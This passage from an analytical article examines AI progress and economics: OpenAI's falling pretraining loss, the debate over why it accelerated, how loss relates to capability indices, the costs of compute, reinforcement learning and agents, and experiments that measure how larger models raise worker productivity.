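| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

The values are far below the losses of around 2 in the Chinchilla experiments, mainly because program code is more predictable than ordinary prose. Small gains per token multiply over a long text, as in the ten-token sums. Between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, the loss per token fell by 0.15, which makes the correct text about three million times as probable over a passage of 100 tokens.

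Pachocki linked the mathematics results to 0.76 after they had happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which point on this scale (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 was at least public in advance, although "transformative" is too vague to test clearly.

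METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the earlier rate and about eight months at the later rate.

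The ratio of seven is uncertain. METR's range is about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll. The ratio also depends heavily on the starting point. A rate of 0.022 a year adds up to about 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was already that large. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, whose loss was close to that of the later GPT-5.5. A fit that began with GPT-4 would therefore show an even flatter line before 2026 and a larger ratio.

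OpenAI's chart also has dates on the horizontal axis, not compute, so it cannot confirm or refute a scaling law. Raschka asked for the same chart with training FLOP on that axis. Without it, outsiders can only guess how much extra compute the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 represents. If κ were 0.18 for this text too, OpenAI would have needed about 13 times the compute with unchanged methods if the floor were 0.5, and about 1,000 times if it were 0.7.

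### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The acceleration might come from faster research, from a backlog of delayed improvements, or from the way OpenAI measured the loss.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may have distorted the measurement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI moved to one with about 200,000 for GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, and each is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the chart look too flat before 2026. It could not have caused the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers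 again, to one with shorter tokens.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the test text. OpenAI measured the loss on code, and developers now train their models more heavily on code, so the loss on code could fall faster than the models improve in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested a similar possibility on 19 models whose parameters are public. It measured their losses on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and the main result hardly changed with the choice of text. This weakens Ord's objection but does not rule it out, because the 19 models do not include OpenAI's and public code differs from one company's codebase. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same series for ordinary prose.

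OpenAI also acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out text. All 13 models were tested on the same passages, so an unusually difficult passage would raise every model's loss without changing the trend much. Random error could shift individual points and, because there are few models after February 2026, considerably change the later slope. But random error is unlikely to have caused the whole fall, which continued from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 and then to the unreleased model that METR left out.

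If the fall is real, it may still be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the date of METR's break. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then used computing capacity that had become available in the meantime for a series of larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left enough time, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw treats this as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

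The flat stretch before 2026 fits this account well. A straight line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 in about September 2026 falls by roughly 0.04 a year, about twice METR's earlier rate rather than seven times that rate. Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published in December, are a useful comparison because Anthropic had no such pause. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. It thinks part of the difference arises because Anthropic's loss had kept falling beforehand, as Techkoll reports. The two companies used different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

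Catching up probably explains much of OpenAI's acceleration, but perhaps not all of it, since Anthropic's curve seems to have steepened too. The next few models should help show how much of it was catching up. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in five or six months. If OpenAI was mainly working through a backlog, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone. Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, which would keep the curve steep or make it steeper.

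### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Kaplan and METR compare the loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which trained o3 to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either model but scored below o3. GPT-5.2, whose loss was still near GPT-4's, reached 152 in December 2025, according to the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

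Pachocki acknowledges that written-out reasoning does not reduce perplexity. In a loss measurement, the model predicts someone else's text and has no chance to stop and work things out. A benchmark usually lets the model write thousands of tokens before it answers, and reinforcement learning improves how it uses them.

Ivanov estimated how much of the progress happens at constant loss. The 19 models had all had reasoning training, came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences in tokenizers and fitted a formula of this form:

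ECI = a − b·(log-perplexity of the base model) + c·(release date)

A base model is the model at the end of pretraining. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (the coefficient c, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on a lower loss.

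The estimate leaves out the initial gain from moving from ordinary models to reasoning models, because the sample contains only reasoning models. At 6.9 points a year, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken more than three years, but OpenAI achieved it in about one. The date effect also includes other changes over time, such as longer answers and better task-specific training data, so c does not measure reinforcement learning alone. Ivanov does not know whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

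The loss and the index also accelerated at different times. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. When the loss began to fall steeply in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching acceleration. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. That is a gain of 14 points over GPT-5.2 in less than a year, roughly matching the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI had already estimated for the best models.

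nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, looked at the companies separately. The growth in ECI roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Some people attributed the later change to coding agents that help to develop new models, but nobody had offered that explanation for OpenAI's in 2024, when such agents were much weaker. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies gained from large-scale reinforcement learning and that Anthropic simply did so later. If so, the timing fits Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability a great deal and hardly changed the loss.

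It is harder to explain why ECI did not speed up in 2026. If b and c in Ivanov's formula had stayed constant for OpenAI's models, ECI should have grown faster when the loss was falling seven times as fast. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offer a tentative explanation in a research note, summarised by Techkoll, that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays the same. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of output tokens before 2026 and more from pretraining since then. ECI would then grow steadily if one source of progress slowed about as much as the other sped up, which would be something of a coincidence.

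A benchmark that leaves little room for extra output gives the idea some indirect support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the arrival of reasoning models. On the fourth, based on WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted the results best. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI itself suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. A more direct test would give OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2026 the same limit on output tokens and check whether their scores turn upwards in 2026 as the loss turns down.

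A single loss figure also hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI and a record 170 on the mathematics part of the index, but on software engineering it scored 164 against 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI measures its loss on program code, yet its model led in mathematics. A model with a very high loss can also still be capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to some tokens that occur, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable.

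Loss is most useful for comparing base models that share a recipe, meaning the same mix of text, tokenizer and general design. Kaplan values it for this purpose because Anthropic can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer can also use earlier models from the same recipe to forecast benchmark scores, though the published tests suggest that this works for only about half of benchmarks. Two models with equal losses can differ in capability as much as GPT-4o and o3 do if they come from different recipes or have had different amounts of reinforcement learning. An unchanged loss is therefore weak evidence that a company's models have stopped improving, as OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 shows.

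## What the next improvement costs

A developer can lower a model's loss by buying more computation or by getting more out of each operation. Buying more computation gets steeply more expensive as the loss falls, but better methods and cheaper chips can lower the total cost. Whether progress is becoming more expensive depends on whether the need for computation grows faster than methods and chip prices improve.

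### Moving along the curve and shifting it

Let M be the money a developer spends on a training run, p the price of one operation, and A the efficiency of its methods and data compared with some older reference method. The money buys C = M/p operations, which achieve as much as A·C operations would have achieved with the older method. The product A·C is the effective compute. Putting it into the scaling law for the reducible loss R gives

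R = K·(A·M/p)^(−κ)

and solving for M gives the cost of reaching a given loss:

M = (p/A)·(K/R)^(1/κ)

A developer moves along the curve by raising M while p and A stay the same. With κ at 0.18, each further 1% cut in the reducible loss raises the cost of a run by about 5.6%. That is an extra $5.6 million for a $100 million run and $56 million for a $1 billion run. Better methods, better data and cheaper chips shift the curve by lowering p/A, which reduces the cost of reaching every level of loss by the same proportion.

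The extra $5.6 million applies to a developer still deciding how large to make a run. A developer that has already finished the $100 million run may have to start again and pay the full $105.6 million. The formula also leaves out what developers spend on salaries and experiments to raise A.

Whether a gain counts toward p or A is partly a matter of convention. Lu treats the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", the work that a plain reference version of the model would require. Lower-precision arithmetic, or a design that skips some of the parameters, then counts as a more efficient way to deliver the same logical compute. Other researchers would credit the parameter-skipping design to better methods. The total cost is the same either way, provided no gain is counted twice.

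Suppose a $100 million training run in year 0 produces a model that scores 100 on the invented index used earlier, which rises ten points for each hundredfold increase in compute. Each year, a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations as the year before and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute per dollar grows about 4.1-fold.

| Spending on the run | Score in year 0 | Score in year 1 | Score in year 2 |
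|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100.0 | 103.1 | 106.1 |
| $200 million | 101.5 | 104.6 | 107.6 |
| $300 million | 102.4 | 105.5 | 108.5 |
| $400 million | 103.0 | 106.1 | 109.1 |

Within any one year, returns diminish. The second $100 million adds 1.5 points, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.6. Yet the same budget buys about 3.1 points more each year, and by year 1 a $100 million run does slightly better than a $400 million run did in year 0. The cost of scoring 100 falls from $100 million to $24 million. (The cost of a fixed score is a safer measure than points per dollar, because the index has no natural zero.)

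### What a chart against time mixes together

If the developer in the example doubles its spending each year, its scores go from 100 to 104.6 to 109.1, which is almost a straight line when plotted against the date. Of the roughly 4.6 points gained each year, better methods supply 2.4, larger budgets 1.5 and cheaper operations 0.7. The chart doesn't show this split, but it matters for forecasting because the line would lose a third of its slope if budgets stopped growing and about half if methods stopped improving.

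OpenAI's chart of loss against release date has the same limitation. If gw is right about the steep fall in 2026, the rate Cotra and Denain report reflects both a shift of the curve caused by the backlog of research and a movement along it caused by the larger runs.

Steady progress over time is compatible with very steep diminishing returns. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, assumes a constant yearly budget and an efficiency that doubles g times a year. After the first few years, the loss falls roughly as

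2^(−κ·g·t)

where t is the time in years. This is an exponential decline, even though the loss is only a weak power of compute. Lu's example uses κ = 0.048 and no floor, so cutting the loss to 68% of its starting value takes about 3,000 times the compute. If efficiency doubles every two years, a developer gets there in about 20 years on a constant budget. If it doubles every six months, as in the example above, the same equation gives about six years.

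### How fast the inputs are changing

Hao and Merrill put the growth in training compute at about fivefold a year and the fall in the price of an operation at 27% a year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives a similar long-run fall of around 30% a year but reports that the price rose 30% over four months in early 2026. Todd suggests that demand for coding agents may have caused a temporary jump, or that prices may have begun a longer climb as AI work becomes more valuable. If methods were still improving threefold a year, they would have improved by about 44% in those four months, but the higher price would have reduced the gain in effective compute per dollar to 11%.

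Estimates of the improvement in methods vary much more than estimates of the price. The threefold yearly figure comes from Epoch AI, whose *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. Its median estimate is 16-fold a year and its mean about 58-fold. The analysis has to leave out models whose training compute is unknown, such as OpenAI's o1, which would have been the first in its capability tier and may have used less compute than the model used as the starting point instead. If it did, leaving it out makes later efficiency gains look larger.

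The usual trends, in which compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, also fit OpenAI's losses badly. Together they would multiply effective compute by 15 a year, or about 13,000 times over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and the model with a loss of 0.76, well above the 13-fold to 1,000-fold increase estimated earlier from the fall in loss. With κ at 0.18, growth that large would require a loss floor of about 0.73, but Pachocki expects OpenAI's models to reach 0.68 to 0.70. Either κ is much smaller for OpenAI's code than for the Chinchilla text, or OpenAI's effective pretraining compute grew far more slowly than the trend. The second explanation agrees with gw's account of two years without successful scale-ups.

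### Gains from data and gains from models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) used experiments to separate two causes of the shift. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the model's design and training settings) and a public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of recipes and texts from different years, with up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and repeated runs to reduce the noise. Comparing losses on one fixed text would have been misleading because the training texts differed.

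At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold over the period, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding an effect for the model recipe to an effect for the training text accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, whereas threefold a year would have come to 729-fold.

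The 2019 text, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick pages likely to improve a model. The recipes also changed between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, both in the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and in many details of the design.

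Chinchilla used about 59,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the text carefully, while a large one can learn from a great deal of mediocre text. Strict filtering would also mean training a large model on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than training it on a bigger collection of lower average quality.

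The experiment probably understates the value of model research as well. Much of that research made large runs possible by keeping training stable and using memory more efficiently, which saves little compute at 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic text, meaning text written by models. If synthetic text is a poor substitute for new human text, the largest source of gains in their experiment will eventually run short, because developers can filter a fixed collection only so many times.

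### Improvements that help only large runs

Some methods save little compute in a small run but a great deal in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives invented figures for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model's parameters for each token. Using it might be equivalent to having 1.1 times as much compute at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as much at 10^25 FLOP.

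In terms of the scaling law, such a method raises the exponent. If the old method follows K·C^(−κ) and the new one K′·C^(−κ′), the old method needs G times as much compute to match the new one, where

G = (K/K′)^(1/κ)·C^(κ′/κ − 1)

When the exponents are equal, G is the same at every scale, and a single number A describes the improvement. When κ′ is larger than κ, G grows with compute. Davidson's figures correspond to a rise in κ from 0.18 to only 0.20, which could easily be smaller than the error in a fitted curve.

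As a result, estimates of efficiency depend on the size of the runs. Tests at 10^19 FLOP understate the gains from methods that help more at larger scale, which may explain part of the gap between Patel and Han's 44-fold estimate and the usual ones. Estimates from the largest models overstate those gains if the purpose is to predict progress without more compute. Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of these methods, which would make discoveries look more frequent than they were. If so, measured progress in methods would slow if growth in compute slowed.

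Davidson works through a company's natural calculation. In 2025 the company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company would train a model with its 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that growth rate is about a quarter lower than the first estimate.

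The 3.3-fold figure suits a forecast of the next, larger model, while the 2.5-fold figure suits a forecast for a period in which research speeds up but growth in the supply of chips does not. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months and concludes that the bias is small, because compute grows little between measurements. The bias would be much larger for a method discovered when training runs used 10^22 FLOP and assessed after they had grown a thousandfold.

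### The price of reinforcement learning

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) estimates from OpenAI's published charts that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute raises scores about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. In the o1 chart, 100 times the inference compute raised the score on AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the RL compute. A later chart for o3 roughly matches this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

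These gains added little to total training compute at first because developers started with so little RL. Suppose RL compute is a fraction r of pretraining compute. Increasing RL compute tenfold then multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r).

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total training compute after ten times the RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
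| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, each row brings about the same gain as letting the model use three times as many tokens. The RL curve stays the same throughout, but each gain costs more because RL makes up a growing share of the total training cost. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025 and that the other leading companies were not far behind. He estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute, and concluded that cheap gains from RL were nearly over.

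Longer answers may still cost more than additional RL. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, including RL, and $2 billion a year to run. Generating three times as many tokens would add $4 billion a year. If RL is 1% of pretraining, ten times as much RL would add about $90 million, once. If RL equals pretraining, the same increase would add $4.5 billion, about the extra cost of 13 months of longer answers, which a heavily used model could justify.

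Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 chart, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. In another study, at much smaller scales, one RL algorithm had more than twice the slope of another on comparable benchmarks. If OpenAI doubled its RL slope, a tenfold increase in RL compute would help as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and the 10,000-fold requirement would fall to 100-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to save compute on RL when it was a small part of the budget.

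Epoch AI accepts that RL works largely by teaching models to use longer outputs. Ord goes further in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* and attributes most of the recent progress to the longer outputs themselves. In one early comparison, RL improved the score a little at a fixed output length, and improved it much more by letting the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. But a model without the extra RL cannot do some tasks with any number of tokens, so developers cannot always exchange RL for inference at a fixed rate. Ord also assumed that growth in pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's losses in 2026 show that it has resumed.

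Developers can also spend more on inference by running several agents on one task. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Toby Ord found four agents together needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Because they worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time.

### What an agent costs per task

METR rates AI agents, models that use tools to work through a task over many steps, by their time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Horizons have grown exponentially, and so has the computation agents use per task. If the cost per task grows faster than the horizon, agents become more expensive relative to the people they might replace.

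In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examines a 2025 METR chart that plots several models' horizons against the amount they may spend on each task. He defines the hourly cost as the cost of a task at the model's horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human working time. Each curve has a "sweet spot" where the hourly cost is lowest. This lowest cost ranges from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. The average return peaks at the sweet spot, but marginal returns begin to diminish earlier, not at the sweet spot itself as Ord says.

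Beyond the sweet spot, hourly costs climb quickly. For GPT-5, Ord reads off about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours. The total cost rises from about $10 to $240, so the extra hour and a quarter costs $184 per hour, well above the human wage. For o3, the average reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but warns that the sample is small and that METR's cost estimates for the newer OpenAI models may be several times too high because they used o1's prices.

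*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, disputes the conclusion. Redwood separates two reasons an agent might cost more to run. The agent may be doing longer tasks, for which a person would also charge more, or it may be using more computation for a task of the same length. Only the second makes AI work less competitive with human work.

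A more detailed Redwood Research analysis tests this on METR's records of individual runs. It multiplies the tokens in each run by the model's list price, then divides by the cost of a person doing the same task. For successful runs near each model's 50% horizon, the leading models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share did not trend upward from one model to the next. The analysis then counts a success only if it costs less than a set fraction of the human cost. Since 2024, the horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with a limit of one quarter or one thirty-second of the human cost, or with no limit.

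| | Ord | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of cost | Spending limit per task needed to reach a horizon | Tokens used in successful runs |
| Compared with | Length of the horizon | Human cost of the same task |
| Prices | METR's estimates, with o1 prices for newer OpenAI models | List prices for each model, with some substitutes |
| Result | Hourly cost rises with the horizon | Share of human cost does not rise |

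The two measures can differ widely for the same model. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but by Ord's method it needs a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. METR applies one limit to every task and counts unfinished runs as failures. A higher limit lets the model finish some tasks of four hours or more, and those successes raise the whole fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Ord's method therefore divides the price of a long task by the length of a shorter one. Redwood estimates that this overstates the hourly cost by 9 to 64 times, depending on the model. That variation is large enough to create or hide a trend among a few models.

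Redwood's criticism is convincing on the level of costs, and its spending limits are the better test of the trend. But its 3% figure covers only successful attempts. If half the attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, each completed task costs 6% of the human price, or 18% if a failure costs five times as much as a success. Including failures did raise the cost figures for OpenAI's early reasoning models, but it did not produce an upward trend. Neither analysis includes the time people spend finding out which attempts failed, which could easily cost more than the tokens. The successful runs may also have been on the easier tasks of a given length.

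Both sides compare models at the limit of what they can do. Once a model has reached a capability, the cost of that capability falls quickly, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year according to Epoch AI. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Some of the decline comes from training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. But even on Ord's figures, work that cost $120 an hour with GPT-5 would cost $12 to $24 an hour a year later at Epoch AI's rate.

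## What the next improvement is worth

AI work can get cheaper and still not be worth buying. A better model is worth only what it adds to the models people already have. This added value, called the marginal task value, comes from the extra, faster or better work that one more step of capability makes possible. It depends on which tasks the older model already does well, the price of the output, and the other inputs that extra output requires.

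A freelance translator might finish eight documents a day with the current model and sell them for $40 each. After paying an editor $10 per document, the translator keeps $240 a day. If a better model raises output to ten documents and the price stays the same, the translator keeps $300, so the improvement is worth $60 a day to them. If every translator gets the same model and competition pushes the price down to $34, the translator keeps $24 per document, or $240 a day again, and clients receive the improvement's value as lower prices. If the editor has time for only eight documents a day, the other two stay unsold, and neither the translator nor the clients gain.

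### Altman's argument

In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in the essay *Three Observations* that AI's value would grow fast enough to justify ever larger investment. He starts from the claim that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. He thinks developers can spend arbitrary amounts on these resources and still get predictable gains.

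He also says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. His example is the price per token, which fell 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, much faster than tenfold a year.

Altman's last premise is that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

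Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the premise about logarithms works best as a definition. Let one step of intelligence be a tenfold increase in compute, I = log₁₀ C, and suppose each step multiplies value by g. Then

V = V₀·g^I = V₀·C^(log₁₀ g)

Value that grows exponentially with intelligence therefore grows only as a power law in compute, with log₁₀ g in place of κm. Returns are constant if g is 10, diminishing if it is smaller, and increasing if it is larger.

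| Compute | Value triples at each step | Value rises tenfold at each step | Value grows faster than exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 9 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 1,000 | 216 |
| 10,000 | 81 | 10,000 | 11,664 |

In the last column the multipliers are 2, 6, 18 and 54. Growth of this kind eventually overtakes compute, however slowly it starts, whereas exponential growth may never do so. Altman's case therefore depends on growth being "super-exponential", and the essay offers no measurements to support that. The premise can still be restated as a prediction that the elasticity of value with respect to compute should rise as compute grows and eventually exceed 1.

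Even if the premise is true, investors may not get the returns they need, because socioeconomic value includes whatever the translator's clients save, and the developer collects none of that. Investment can still keep growing if the premise is false, because cheaper compute and new uses both raise the most profitable training budget even when returns diminish.

### Translators with better models

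*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) measured an elasticity of this kind in a preregistered experiment, with the analysis plan made public beforehand. Merali recruited 300 professional translators, who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated six short texts, the first without help to measure their skill. For the other five, Merali randomly assigned each translator one of 13 models of different sizes, or no model. Experienced translators graded the results out of seven. Participants received $10 for the whole set and $2 more for each text graded six or higher, so earnings per minute reflected both speed and quality.

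Having any model cut the average time per text from 601 seconds to 414, or 31%. Among the translators with a model, a tenfold increase in its training compute cut the time by a further 12.3% and raised grades by a quarter of a point. It also raised earnings by $0.19 a minute, or 16.1% of the $1.18 average. Since 1.161 is 10 to the power 0.065, the elasticity of earnings with respect to compute is about 0.065, so doubling the compute raises earnings by about 4.6%.

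The estimate is imprecise. Merali gives a p-value of 0.001, but the standard error in the paper's regression table implies a p-value of about 0.01 and a 95% interval of roughly $0.04 to $0.34 a minute. The elasticity could therefore be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.11, which is still far below 1. With κ at 0.18, an elasticity of 0.065 means that earnings rise by 0.36% when the reducible loss falls by 1%. With constant returns, they would rise by 5.6%.

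Translators can earn money without a model, so a buyer pays only for what the model adds. Translators with a model worked 45% faster than those without one. By Merali's estimate, ten times the compute would raise that gain to 66%, an increase of nearly half. This implies an elasticity of about 0.16 with respect to compute, which is a better figure for pricing a model, though returns still diminish steeply.

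Merali fits earnings as a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so in Altman's terms value grows linearly with intelligence. The experiment can't rule out faster growth, because its models covered only a little over a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, the straight line predicts a 32% rise, and an exponential curve with the same starting slope predicts about 35%. Detecting an elasticity that rises with compute would take a much wider range.

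The gains behind this average also differed widely by skill, since a model close to a worker's own level has less to add. With each tenfold increase in compute, translators who had been slower than the median on the unaided text saved 21.1% of their time, while the faster ones saved 4.9%.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

A year later, a second paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), reported a preregistered experiment on over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks of about 26 minutes each, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts, with one of 13 models or none. They earned $15 for an acceptable result, or $30 if it was graded at least five out of seven. Access to a model raised base earnings from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute, and earnings including bonuses from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute.

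Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. A tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6%, which means the elasticity of speed with respect to compute was less than 0.03. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, so Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better methods.

That split deserves little weight. The compute estimate has a p-value of about 0.31, so an estimate at least this large would turn up by chance about three times in ten if compute made no difference. Newer models also tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate from a regression on compute alone includes some of the benefit of better methods. Even if compute had caused the entire yearly gain, the elasticity of speed with respect to compute would be only about 0.05.

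Progress was slower on what Merali calls agentic tasks, which require several steps with outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The time these tasks took fell by 4.8% a year, compared with 10.7% for analysis and writing tasks, and the 4.8% decline is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Participants had only a text chat window with limited tool access, so the result applies to people using a chatbot to help with agentic work and is weak evidence about the coding agents that companies sell in 2026.

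Merali also had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone. Their average grade rose by half a point with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above six, against 3.5 for people without help. People working with a model scored about 4.3 whichever model they used, because they improved the weakest models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. Editing the best models' answers cost them money, since submitting those answers unchanged would usually have earned the bonus. The scores for people working with a model are noisy averages across only 13 models, so they could still rise modestly with compute. Noise is less likely to explain the gap between 4.3 and 6.

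### Small gains and many users

A large training run can pay for itself even when the elasticity is small, because the developer pays for the run once and every user benefits. Suppose each user does $5,000 worth of work a year with a model's help, and a developer is considering spending $10 billion on its next run instead of $1 billion. If Merali's 16.1% applies, the larger run is worth $805 a year to each user. The developer would recover the extra $9 billion within a year from about 11 million users if they pay the full value of the gain, or from about 112 million if it can charge only a tenth of that value.

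According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Many of them don't use AI for paid work, but 112 million paying users is at least conceivable. The next tenfold increase is much harder to justify. It costs another $90 billion and, on Merali's straight line, adds the same $805 per user. At a tenth of that value per user, the developer would need 1.1 billion paying users to recover the cost.

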